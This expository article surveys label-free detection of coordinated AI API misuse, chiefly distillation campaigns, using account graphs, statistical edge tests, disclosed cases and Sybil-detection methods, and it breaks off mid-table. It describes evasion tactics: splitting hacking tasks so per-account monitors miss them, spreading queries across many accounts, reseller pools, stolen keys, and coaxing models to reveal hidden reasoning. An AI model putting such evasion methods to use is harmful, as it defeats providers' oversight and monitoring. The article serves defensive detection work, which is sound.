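# Finding coordinated misuse of AI APIs from account graphs without labelled attacks

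## What does an AI provider record, and how do the records become a graph of accounts?

Companies that build large language models sell access to them over the internet. These hosted models run on the provider's computers, and customers never receive a copy. A customer's program sends text and gets text back through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format for requests between programs. To use the API, a customer opens an account, which links a sign-up record, a means of payment and one or more secret keys. Every request includes a key so that the provider knows whom to bill. The provider's servers also record each request in a request log, with the account, the time, where the request came from, the model used and the amount of text.

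Most customers write software or summarise documents. A few do things the provider forbids, such as preparing cyberattacks or collecting the model's answers in bulk to train a competing model (a *distillation campaign*). Anyone doing this at scale has good reason to use more than one account. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three distillation campaigns against Claude models that together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A *campaign* here means misuse of a model that one *operator*, a person or an organisation, directs through many accounts.

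Researchers who study fake accounts on social networks, fraud in online shops and malicious traffic inside encrypted connections have methods that need no labelled examples. An AI provider faces a similar problem when it tries to find a campaign from the links among its accounts without a labelled example of one. But the methods rely on certain records, so whether any of them would work for the provider depends first on what it logs.

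### Metadata and content

*Content* is the text of the prompt and the model's response. *Metadata* is whatever else the provider records, such as time, size, network address, payment method and client software. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Your data* makes nearly the same distinction, separating "customer content" from "system data", which includes account details, usage statistics, billing information and support requests. System data also includes the structured output schema, a template that a customer's program uses to force the response into fixed fields. If two accounts send the same unusual template, the provider can see that they are similar without reading any prompts.

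The distinction between content and metadata matters because a provider does not always keep both. By default, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, but approved customers can have their content excluded. For those customers, metadata may be most of what remains. OpenAI also counts the score a safety classifier assigns to a prompt as metadata, but software has to read the prompt to produce it. Such scores belong with content when the question is what a provider can learn without reading prompts or responses.

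Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, sorts an imaginary provider's records by how much processing they need. The lowest tier holds plain facts: the number of requests in a session, the amount of text in and out, the gaps between requests, the number of refusals, and whether the address belongs to a data centre or to a VPN (a service that relays traffic to hide its origin). The next tier holds scores that another model computes, such as how predictable a prompt's wording is. The top tier holds signals that exist only across accounts: how many accounts share an address or a device, how many sign-ups arrived in the same window ("registration velocity"), and how many sessions run at once. Lee simulated all of the data, so the list is not evidence of what any real company logs, though none of the items is unusual.

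### Why not judge each account on its own?

Most monitors score one account or conversation at a time and raise an alarm if the score is high. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) show how an attacker can exploit this. They built a system in which a supervising model split a hacking task into narrow jobs, disguised each one as ordinary engineering, and gave it to a separate model without any information about the rest. A standard monitor, which received one job at a time, missed most of these attacks.

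Splitting a task into parts can hide its purpose, and spreading its queries over many accounts can hide its volume. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, planted simulated distillation campaigns in real chat traffic. Fifty accounts shared about 1,640 queries a week, or some 33 each, which was no more than a typical user sent in the same week. Monitors that scored each account separately caught the campaign in at most 1% of weeks. An account that asks 33 mathematics questions in a week is not suspicious, and the unusual pattern, fifty accounts working through the same kind of material, shows up only when the accounts are examined together.

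Two older terms describe such groups. A *Sybil account* is one of many accounts that a single party controls while posing as many parties. A *fraud ring* is a group of accounts that commit fraud together and share resources, targets or timing. A campaign's accounts are Sybil accounts almost by definition, but an existing detector can flag them as a fraud ring only if they share something that the provider can record.

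The usual way to build a detector is to train a classifier on labelled examples of attacks and ordinary use. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes the supply of labelled examples as a long-standing bottleneck for online abuse detection in general, because human moderators cannot label fast enough to keep up with changing threats. The shortage is probably worse for misuse of AI models. Lee knows of no public labelled dataset and argues that one is unlikely, because a provider that published its confirmed attacks would reveal how much had got through, invite legal trouble, and show attackers which signatures its detectors catch. *Label-free detection* needs no labelled examples. It looks for suspicious structure in the data, such as a group of accounts with too many links among them to be an accident, or for departures from the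 normal range, such as a week unlike previous weeks.

### Precision, recall and the cost of a false alarm

A label-free detector still needs marking, and the usual marks presuppose that somebody eventually learns the truth. Call the campaign accounts that a detector flags true positives (TP) and those it misses false negatives (FN). Ordinary accounts that it flags are false positives (FP), and those it leaves alone are true negatives (TN). Then:

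- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of campaign accounts that the detector catches;
- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged accounts that deserve it;
- false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of ordinary accounts that it flags;
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), a single number that is high only if precision and recall both are.

Most detectors give each account a score, and the provider picks the threshold above which an account is flagged. AUC is the area under the curve that plots recall against false-positive rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen campaign account scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is a perfect ranking.

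Suppose that 1,000 of a provider's million accounts belong to campaigns, a *base rate* of 0.1%. A detector with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would catch 800 campaign accounts and flag 9,990 innocent ones, so its precision would be about 7% and its F1 about 0.14. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) treats the catch rate at a chosen false-positive rate as a key measure, because whoever runs the model can tolerate stopping or escalating only a small fraction of legitimate traffic. AUC can mislead here because it also counts thresholds that no provider would use. In one of Khilar's comparisons, a detector with an AUC of 0.97 caught 70% of campaigns at a 1% false-alarm rate, while one with an AUC of 0.88 caught 80% at the same rate.

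### From log entries to a graph

A graph is a set of *nodes* with *edges* between some of them. The *degree* of a node is the number of its edges. A *connected component* is a set of nodes in which a path of edges joins any two nodes and no edge leads to a node outside the set. In an *account graph*, the nodes are accounts and sometimes also the resources they use.

An AI provider has to infer every edge between two accounts from something they have in common, because customers don't message or pay each other through the API. Social networks and payment systems can instead build their graphs from recorded friendships, messages and transfers. The AI provider can link accounts that are unrelated or miss links between accounts that are related.

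The log directly supplies one kind of edge, between an account and each resource (address, card or device) it has used. These edges form a *bipartite* graph, with accounts on one side and resources on the other. An account's degree is the number of resources it has used, and a resource's degree is the number of accounts that have used it. Inference starts with the next step, *projection*. *How null-model constraints affect statistical validation in projected bipartite networks* (Catalano and Mantegna, 2026) defines projection onto one side as connecting two nodes whenever they share at least one neighbour on the other side, and weighting the edge by the number of shared neighbours.

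Projection is convenient but can mislead. An address with 1,000 accounts behind it turns into 499,500 edges. Three accounts that all used one card form the same triangle as three accounts in which each pair shared a different card, although the two patterns suggest different explanations. If A shares a card with B, and B shares an address with C, then A and C fall into the same connected component even if they have nothing in common. In large datasets, such chains can connect almost everything. Tumminello, Miccichè and colleagues (2010), in *Statistically validated networks in bipartite complex systems*, projected a film database by linking any two films with an actor in common. Of the 78,686 films that had a link, 77,193 fell into a single component. A provider that treated each connected component of its raw account graph as a campaign could easily end up with one "campaign" that contained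 most of its customers.

### What could count as an edge?

The *network address* is the obvious way to link accounts, since the provider gets one with every request, and correlated addresses helped Anthropic trace the campaigns it disclosed. But API traffic mostly comes from servers, many of them in rented data centres, so unrelated customers share the same blocks of addresses. Operators can also pay for more addresses. In Lee's simulation, a distillation campaign has on average about twelve accounts, which share around five addresses, eight devices and ten email domains. The more skilled the operator, the less the accounts share, until each has nearly its own set. Lee chose these values by judgement, not measurement, but it is plausible that skilled operators' accounts share less.

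A *payment card* is harder to vary, because somebody has to issue it. Most cards also belong to only one account, so a card on forty accounts stands out without any statistics. But the model's provider may have no card to record for a customer who reaches the model through a cloud company's platform, because that customer may pay the cloud company instead.

A *device fingerprint* combines facts about a machine, such as browser version, screen size and installed fonts, that together nearly identify it. The provider can take one when somebody signs up or opens the account page in a browser. A script that calls the API has no screen or fonts, but it does have a client library and a characteristic way of opening an encrypted connection. Every customer with the same version of the same library leaves much the same trace, however, and Lee assumes that skilled operators can fake this trace.

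*Sign-up details* include the email domain, the phone number, the name's style and the registration time. Lee gives a campaign's account creation dates a standard deviation of 14 days × (1 − s), where s is the operator's skill on a scale from 0 to 1. The most skilled operators, at 0.95, register all their accounts within a day or two. That burst raises registration velocity, so the operator has to compensate by giving every account its own address.

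*Co-activity in time* can be handled the same way by dividing the month into slots and treating each slot as a resource. Accounts run by one scheduler tend to start and stop together, or to take turns, with one starting when another reaches its usage limit. Accounts that take turns overlap less than they would by chance. *A primer on statistically validated networks* (2019) notes that the statistical test for shared neighbours can also detect unusually low overlap, though with less power. This is useless for addresses, since two accounts normally share none, but it might work for hours. Two accounts that are each active in 300 of a month's 720 hours should coincide in about 125 of them by chance, give or take 6 or 7. An overlap of 60 would need explaining, though the reason might be that the customers are in different time zones, such as those of Berlin and San Francisco.

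*Request settings* are the choices that a program sends along with the prompt, such as the model version, length limit, degree of randomness, available tools and output template. Many customers leave the defaults alone, so only unusual combinations help link accounts. An operator who suspects that the provider compares settings can easily change them.

A provider that reads prompts can add edges between accounts whose prompts are similar. A provider that does not read them depends on metadata, which often does not reach it intact. In a September 2026 joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, warn of third-party aggregators that automatically obscure their users' metadata.

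### How surprising is a shared address?

Suppose two accounts have each used 20 addresses out of 10,000 and have 3 in common. If we assume for now that all addresses are equally likely, should the graph have an edge between the two accounts?

By chance one expects 20 × 20 / 10,000 = 0.04 shared addresses, so 3 is far above expectation. Tumminello and colleagues make this exact with the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws from an urn without replacement. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n, the probability of exactly x shared addresses is

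P(x) = C(20, x) × C(9,980, 20 − x) / C(10,000, 20).

Adding up the terms for x = 3 and above gives the *p-value*, the probability of an overlap at least this large if both accounts had picked their addresses at random. It is about 7.6 in a million, or one in 130,000 pairs, which most sciences would accept as enough to reject chance as the explanation.

Three shared addresses are not enough to link two accounts here, because the provider compares every pair of accounts rather than one pair chosen in advance. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs. If the chance that two unrelated accounts share three addresses is 7.6 in a million, about 3.8 million pairs would do so by coincidence. A provider that accepted every such pair would therefore draw about 3.8 million edges between innocent accounts, even if there were no campaigns.

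Adding a campaign of 1,000 accounts shows how this affects a real signal. The campaign's operator owns 200 of the addresses and gives each account 20 of them at random. The campaign contains 499,500 pairs of accounts.

| Addresses shared, at least | Probability by chance | Chance edges among a million accounts | Edges inside the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.8 million | 160,000 |
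| 4 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 28,000 | 61,000 |
| 5 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 140 | 17,000 |
| 6 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹² | about 0.5 | 3,700 |
| 7 | 3.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ | about 0.0015 | 590 |

Raising the threshold from three to five increases the campaign's share of the edges from 4% to 99%. The higher threshold keeps only about 3% of the campaign's internal pairs, but those 17,000 edges still connect each of the 1,000 accounts to about 34 others on average, which is plenty for finding a group.

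Statisticians call this the problem of multiple comparisons, and there are two standard corrections for it. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. For a 1% chance of any false edge in 500 billion tests, the p-value must be below 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, which in the example means seven shared addresses. The *false discovery rate* (FDR) correction allows some false edges, as long as they are a small share of those accepted. It sorts the pairs by p-value, smallest first, and accepts the longest list whose largest p-value is no greater than the tolerated share times the length of the list, divided by the number of tests. With a tolerated share of 1%, the threshold in the example is five shared addresses. This threshold is looser because the campaign produces many small p-values, and a small campaign would loosen it much less. FDR seems the better default for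 detection, because missing a group does far more harm than accepting a stray edge.

Both corrections remove many links. In the film database, Tumminello and colleagues kept 7% of the original links under FDR and 1% under Bonferroni. The largest component shrank from 77,193 films to 30,934 under FDR and 1,627 under Bonferroni. When they randomly rewired the links in each dataset they studied, the Bonferroni test accepted nothing. A provider could run the same check on its own log.

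### Rare resources and common ones

A few addresses, such as the exits of popular VPNs and the gateways of large companies, are shared by a great many accounts, so the example's assumption that all addresses are equally likely is false.

Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 addresses are popular, and that every account takes ten of its 20 addresses from those and ten from the other 9,900. Two unconnected accounts then share one address on average, up from 0.04, and about 6% of all pairs, or some 31 billion, share three or more. No correction for multiple comparisons helps, because the p-values that go into it are already wrong.

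Catalano and Mantegna derive the size of the error. When the graph is sparse, the expected overlap of two accounts with degrees d₁ and d₂, over N resources, is roughly

(d₁ × d₂ / N) × (1 + ρ),

where ρ is the variance of the resources' degrees divided by the square of their mean. If all resources are equally popular, ρ is zero and the urn formula holds. In the example with 100 popular addresses ρ is about 24, which accounts for the jump from 0.04 to 1.

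The same paper also measures the practical effect on three datasets unrelated to fraud. Its benchmark shuffled each two-sided graph many times while keeping every degree on both sides fixed. For genomes linked by shared gene families, where ρ was 0.87, the urn formula accepted 2,067 links and the benchmark 882, a precision of 0.43. For ingredients linked by shared recipes, where ρ was only 0.02, the formula accepted no false links. A model that preserved, on average, the popularity of the resources accepted no false links in any dataset, but it missed between 31% and 57% of the benchmark's links. A hybrid that took its mean from this model and its variance from the urn reached F1 scores between 0.88 and 0.93. The paper stresses that the benchmark is itself a hypothesis about randomness, not the truth. A provider also could not simply adopt the benchmark, because resolving a p-value of 2 ×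 10⁻¹⁴ by shuffling would take at least 50 trillion shuffles.

The weight of an edge therefore has to depend on how popular the shared resource is. One way is to give more weight to less probable coincidences. In the example, the chance that two given accounts both use a particular popular address is one in a hundred. For a particular unpopular address it is about one in a million, so sharing one rare address counts for about as much as sharing three popular ones. For the genomes, Tumminello and colleagues instead sorted the gene families by popularity and tested each class separately, so that rare and common families were never tested together. They could not do this for actors, whose degrees ran from 1 to 247, because there was too little data in each class, and they warned that some false links would remain. The popularity of an AI provider's resources is likely to be at least as uneven.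 A card may be used by one account and a data-centre gateway by thousands, which is a reason to test each type of resource separately before combining the results.

Even a p-value that correctly accounts for each resource's popularity rules out only the possibility that the accounts chose their resources independently. Two developers in the same office don't choose independently, so their link will pass even the strictest test in the table. Khilar had the same problem with queries instead of addresses. Shuffling individual accounts to simulate "no campaign" destroyed the coordination that exists among ordinary users, and the resulting thresholds were too low. Comparing each week with whole, unshuffled past weeks worked better, as long as the comparison was kept up to date. Thresholds fixed on early weeks raised alarms in 12% of later campaign-free weeks instead of the intended 1%. For an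 account graph, the same approach would mean comparing this week's most tightly linked groups with those of earlier weeks, without removing offices, classrooms and shared gateways.

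## What have disclosed campaigns looked like, and what gave them away?

Almost everything the public knows about campaigns against hosted models comes from the companies that stopped them. Anthropic and OpenAI have described some of their cases, and the joint advisory by three US agencies adds some details. The only cases with published account counts are distillation campaigns, so the public knows much less about other kinds of misuse.

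To compare the evidence, we split metadata in two. *Structure* means a link between accounts, such as a shared card or coordinated timing. From here on, *metadata* means only facts about a single account or request, such as that a new account immediately used its full allowance. A prompt that recurs across a hundred accounts also links them, but we count it as content because a provider has to read prompts to notice it.

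### Three campaigns against Claude

In its February 2026 disclosure, Anthropic attributed the 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese AI companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. It counted more than 16 million exchanges, each a prompt with its response. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for just over 150,000.

DeepSeek's campaign accounted for about 1% of the exchanges but left the clearest structural evidence. Its accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns. Anthropic suspected load balancing, which spreads work across accounts so that more requests get through and each account is less conspicuous. An account graph with edges for shared payment methods and active hours would have had a fair chance of linking these accounts. However, Anthropic had also read the prompts, many of which asked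 for step-by-step reasoning or for answers graded against a rubric, and it does not say which evidence it noticed first.

Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types and reached Claude by several routes, which Anthropic says made the accounts harder to recognise as one operation. The published evidence is metadata that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Such a match can show who owns a group of accounts, but Anthropic must already have had some reason to examine them. In much of the February disclosure, Anthropic explains how it identified who was behind the campaigns in more detail than how it found them.

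Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, the operators moved nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours. Many ordinary customers also switch after a release, so one account switching is weak evidence of coordination. Hundreds of accounts switching in the same hour would be more suspicious, and a provider could check for that using only metadata. Anthropic does not say that it ran this check, but it did compare the campaign's timing with MiniMax's public product plans to confirm who was responsible.

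The content signals were much the same in all three cases: a large volume of prompts on a few subjects, highly repetitive wording, and a focus on abilities that are valuable for training a model. Anthropic's example is a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which a customer could send for legitimate reasons. But Anthropic saw variations of such prompts tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

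Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the three companies went through *resellers*, services that sell access through a pool of accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Just Security reports that when Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours. A structural detector might well find such a pool, since one business runs all of it. But the accounts would lead to the reseller, and the same account could carry requests from both a distillation campaign and a student. Anthropic does not say how many of the 24,000 accounts came from resellers' pools, or whether the three campaigns shared any accounts.

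### Alibaba, and a campaign against OpenAI

The next large case became public through a letter that Anthropic sent to two US senators in June 2026. Freifeld's Reuters story, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), reports that Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen, of sending more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* (2026), the operators targeted Claude's skill at software engineering and multi-step tasks. Anthropic declined to discuss specifics, and neither article explains how the company linked the accounts.

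In September, Anthropic published a threat report on operations it had disrupted since December 2025. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of coverage by The Hacker News, puts one Alibaba operation at 151 million exchanges, more than five times the figure in the June letter. The campaign may have continued, Anthropic may have found more of it, or the two figures may describe different operations. ClawBeat also mentions stolen credit cards and illegally obtained API keys, both of which would weaken an account graph. If forty accounts use cards stolen from forty different people, the cards don't link the accounts. A stolen key is worse, because the sign-up details and payment history behind it belong to an innocent customer. Some of the companies also silently passed their own customers' requests on to Claude,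 so those prompts came from real users.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an attempt to extract *protected reasoning*, the internal record of how a model works through a task, which customers normally don't see. The operators manipulated the model into reproducing the reasoning in a form they could read, without breaking into any system.

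This reasoning is more useful to a competitor than ordinary answers. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports an Anthropic test in which a model scored 80.4% on a programming benchmark when trained on Claude's full reasoning, compared with 71.8% when trained on summaries of it. An operator who can get the full reasoning may need fewer requests.

CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI first noticed a little activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, it saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted a similar extraction pattern. By 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the operation, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. The pattern was in the content of the prompts, since OpenAI could not have matched it without examining them. It is less clear how OpenAI linked the other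 11,000 users to the first 4,000. They may have sent similar prompts a few days later, or OpenAI may have traced shared resources from the first 4,000 to the others. OpenAI was unsure whether all the activity was related.

### How many requests did each account send?

| Disclosure | Accounts | Requests | Requests per account | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | about 24,000 | over 16 million | about 670 | not stated |
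| Alibaba | almost 25,000 | 28.8 million | about 1,150 | 45 days |
| Campaign against OpenAI, at its peak | 4,000 | 16,000 | 4 | 2 days |

These averages may hide large differences between companies. If Moonshot had fewer than 1,000 accounts, they averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each, while DeepSeek's and MiniMax's accounts together averaged about 560. The figure of four counts only prompts that fitted the extraction pattern, so the same accounts may also have sent other requests.

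Even so, a limit on volume would not have picked out most of these accounts. Alibaba's 1,150 requests over 45 days average about 26 a day. That is several times what a typical user sent in the chat traffic that Khilar studied, but a developer who leaves a coding agent running can send as many in an hour. A volume limit low enough to stop an account that sends two suspicious prompts a day would also stop nearly every customer.

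Limits can still make a campaign more expensive. The Alibaba campaign collected about 640,000 exchanges a day. With a limit of two requests per account per day, its operators would have needed 320,000 accounts instead of 25,000. That would be prohibitive only if accounts were expensive, and they seem to be cheap, since one reseller can run 20,000 at once.

In their joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that providers watch for accounts that use far more than their subscription would suggest, new accounts that go straight to their maximum usage, and individual accounts with the throughput of a large company. These signals fit a practice described in the advisory, in which Chinese AI companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. A subscription that six people use all day looks different from one with a single user. The same signals might also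 have caught Moonshot's busier accounts, but they would have missed the ones that sent OpenAI four prompts each.

The agencies also describe operators whose software automatically switches routes when a provider blocks one. Each provider then sees only part of the campaign, which is one reason the agencies want companies to share what they find.

### Which signals did the disclosures report?

| Signal | Reported by | Kind |
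|---|---|---|
| Shared payment methods | Anthropic, for DeepSeek | structure |
| Synchronised traffic | Anthropic, for DeepSeek | structure |
| Correlated network addresses | Anthropic, February 2026 | structure |
| Request metadata that matched staff profiles | Anthropic, for Moonshot | metadata |
| Heavy use relative to the subscription, or from a new account | NSA, CISA and FBI | metadata |
| Repetitive prompts on a few subjects | Anthropic, February 2026 | content |
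| Prompts that fit an extraction pattern | OpenAI, via CyberScoop | content |

Anthropic also lists "infrastructure indicators", a phrase loose enough to cover structure and metadata alike.

The structural signals in the table are the kind that label-free detectors look for, but almost all of them come from one disclosure, and most of the detail comes from its smallest campaign. Anthropic used addresses to attribute the campaigns, and it may have needed the prompts to know which addresses to compare. It says it has built classifiers, behavioural fingerprinting and tools for finding coordinated activity across many accounts, but it does not explain how any of them work. The February disclosure leaves out which links Anthropic uses, how it weights them, and how large a group must be to raise an alarm.

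### Evidence from outside platforms

Scammers and propagandists have to publish their material, so a provider can also look there for links between accounts, but distillers keep the outputs they collect, and other people rarely see them.

One OpenAI threat report describes a network on X that spread false claims that someone had compromised ChatGPT users' data. OpenAI assessed the network from the accounts' public behaviour. The same report covers a user who asked ChatGPT for material favourable to the Chinese government and called the social media accounts they operated a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with criticism. The prompts showed that one person was behind many accounts, though these were on social media, not ChatGPT. OpenAI could not establish which institution, if any, the operators belonged to.

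The other case is a "pig butchering" scam, in which the scammer builds a relationship with the victim before asking for money. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), this network often targeted American men in their forties who worked in medicine, and approached them by replying to their Facebook posts about golf. A request for a friendly message about golf looks innocent to the AI provider, but anyone who compares the network's replies on Facebook can see that they target the same kind of man.

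Such public traces can link accounts that share neither an address nor a payment card, if the provider can match its outputs to public posts. To do that, the provider needs access to content or help from the other platform. The match also links the accounts on X or Facebook more directly than those on the AI service, because a scam network with fifty Facebook profiles could write all of its messages from one ChatGPT account.

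### Who ran the campaigns?

None of the three companies accused in February had responded by the time TechInformed published its story, and Alibaba had no comment for The Next Web. The fullest reply has come from China's Ministry of Commerce. The ministry said that US accusations of distillation "lack any actual evidence" and that many US companies had distilled Chinese models, according to the translation in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. It rejected the agencies' advisory in similar terms on 9 September and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique, as eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports.

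The ministry is right that outsiders have little to check. Anthropic names the types of evidence behind its February attributions but has not published the data. Some of that evidence would be strong if outsiders could see it, especially the metadata that Anthropic says it traced to individual researchers at DeepSeek. OpenAI blamed people working on behalf of Moonshot for a "core cluster" of the July activity, but CyberScoop found no technical evidence for this in OpenAI's post, and OpenAI told the outlet that it was withholding further information for security reasons.

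The NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six companies, adding StepFun, Z.AI and Alibaba to the three from February, and list the US models that several of them allegedly copied. The DeepSeek list covers models that the company supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, yet it includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The list cannot be right as written, but the error doesn't show that the distillation never happened. The agencies may have had later versions of the DeepSeek models in mind. OpenAI separately told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to access US models, according to Just Security.

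A provider can ban a campaign's accounts without knowing who pays for them, so much of this dispute doesn't affect detection. The number of operators does matter, however. A detector that put all 15,000 users in OpenAI's case in one group would be correct if they belonged to one campaign, but wrong if several unconnected operators had learned the same trick, even though every account deserved a ban. Anyone who used the published cases to test a detector would face this uncertainty.

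### Bans and error rates

Both companies now act against whole groups of accounts. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (20 November 2026) describes a combination of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. According to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese technology news article, OpenAI bans entire account networks at once, totalling thousands or even tens of thousands of accounts a week. The rate rose noticeably over the summer. The article takes this to mean that when one account is exposed, OpenAI bans every account connected to it. If so, the number of accounts banned depends heavily on how strict OpenAI's test for a connection is.

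The number of bans does not measure how many were deserved. If a detector led to 20,000 bans in a week, 200 would fall on innocent customers at 99% precision and 6,000 at 70%.

The companies have published some error and success rates, but not for identifying campaigns. *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. That is a large improvement in the model's resistance to extraction.

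Anthropic's figure is closer to what one would want. It reports a false-positive rate below 0.1% for the classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning. But that rate is per request, and an account sends many requests. If the rate were exactly 0.1% and errors were independent, an innocent customer who sent 1,150 requests, the average per account in the Alibaba campaign, would have about a 68% chance of at least one false alarm. A provider that banned every account after one blocked request would lose most of its heavy users. Anthropic instead tightens usage limits on accounts that keep trying, and since 24 September it has charged them for blocked requests. It has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack.

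Stopping distillers costs a provider money, because they are paying customers. Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens, the word fragments in which providers measure text. A provider that doesn't look for distillers loses nothing in the short run, which may be part of why so few companies have disclosed anything. Google is one of the few that have. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* mentions a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests to Gemini, close in size to DeepSeek's campaign against Claude.

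Recall is even harder to judge than precision, because nobody has a list of the campaigns that went unnoticed. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence of a fall of around 90 to 99 percent in the amount of data that distillers harvest. That estimate depends on knowing roughly how much they took before and how much they take now, and both figures would presumably omit any distiller that Anthropic never recognised.

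The published cases are also a selected sample. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes its cases as the most notable and novel, not as typical misuse. Shared cards and synchronised traffic may therefore be common among known campaigns partly because they got those campaigns caught. An operator who paid with separate cards, varied the prompts and sent four requests per account would be much less likely to appear in a disclosure.

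## Does Sybil detection based on trust between users transfer?

In a peer-to-peer system, strangers' computers share storage or work without a company in charge. Such a system might keep a file on five machines in case one fails or cheats, but the copies give no protection if one person runs all five. Douceur argued in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that a large system cannot realistically rule this out unless a central authority vouches for each identity. Later researchers tried to replace the authority with trust between users. Whether their methods work for an AI provider depends on whether its customers have any similar trust in each other.

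### Why extra identities are cheap

Without an authority, a computer can test a newcomer itself or rely on participants it has already accepted to vouch for the newcomer. A test might be a puzzle so demanding that one machine can't solve two at once. But the puzzle must be easy enough for the weakest honest machine, so an attacker with 50 times that machine's power can pass as 50 participants. The tests must also happen simultaneously, because otherwise an attacker can solve the puzzles one after another and create any number of identities with a single machine.

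Vouching is no better, because if ten vouchers are enough to admit a newcomer, an attacker with ten identities can admit as many more as it likes. If honest members test newcomers at different times, even an attacker with a single weak machine can show a different identity to each group of ten, so that 10,000 honest members vouch for 1,000 fake identities.

An AI provider is a central authority, so Douceur's negative result does not apply to it directly. The provider still has to tell its customers apart, and *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offers no method for that. *SybilLimit* (Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, 2008) suggests that an authority could issue credentials to actual people or require payment. AI providers already charge for API access, but a valid card does not show that a customer has no other accounts, and one reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts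 at once.

People can also have several accounts without misusing them. *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses* (Viswanath, Post and colleagues, 2010) notes that they often have good reasons for it, such as keeping work and family apart. Similarly, a software company might want one API account for testing and another for its live product.

### Friendship as evidence

Someone running fake accounts on a social network can write any profile but can't make a stranger accept a friend request. *Graph-based Fake Account Detection* (Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan, 2025) gives this as the main reason to look at the graph instead of the profile. The operator can link its own accounts freely, but links between Sybil accounts and honest users, which researchers call *attack edges*, require an honest person's consent and so should be scarce.

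The classic defences test for this scarcity with *random walks*, which start at one account and repeatedly move to a randomly chosen friend. If there are few attack edges, a short walk from an honest account will rarely reach a Sybil.

SybilGuard, the first of these defences, gives each account one long walk, and an account accepts another if their walks cross. Every account forwards walks by a fixed table, so all walks that enter the honest region through the same attack edge merge into a single path, which limits how many Sybils can be accepted. In a simulated network of a million honest users, the limit was about 2,000 Sybils per attack edge. SybilLimit replaces the long walk with many short ones and cuts the limit to about ten. To outnumber the honest users, an operator would need nearly 100,000 attack edges under SybilLimit, compared with 500 under SybilGuard.

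### How SybilRank works

Both of those methods let users check each other without a central operator. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues (2012), in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, designed SybilRank for a company that can see the whole graph. It has four steps:

1. Staff inspect a few accounts and choose some honest ones as *seeds*. The seeds share a fixed amount of "trust" equally, and all other accounts start with none.
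2. In each round, every account divides its trust equally among its friends and keeps only what it receives from them. If deg(u) is the number of u's friends, account v's trust after round i is Tᵢ(v) = Σ Tᵢ₋₁(u) / deg(u), where the sum runs over v's friends u.
3. The rounds stop early, after about log n of them for n accounts.
4. Each account's trust is divided by its number of friends. The accounts with the lowest results are the most suspicious.

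Tᵢ(v) is proportional to the probability that a random walk from a randomly chosen seed is at v after i steps. Cao and colleagues illustrate the method with five honest accounts and four Sybils, joined by one attack edge. Two honest seeds start with 324 units of trust each.

| Account | Friends | Trust after 4 rounds | Trust per friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, seed | 3 | 131 | 43.7 |
| Honest, seed | 2 | 93 | 46.5 |
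| Honest | 3 | 144 | 48 |
| Honest | 2 | 92 | 46 |
| Honest, friend of a Sybil | 3 | 90 | 30 |
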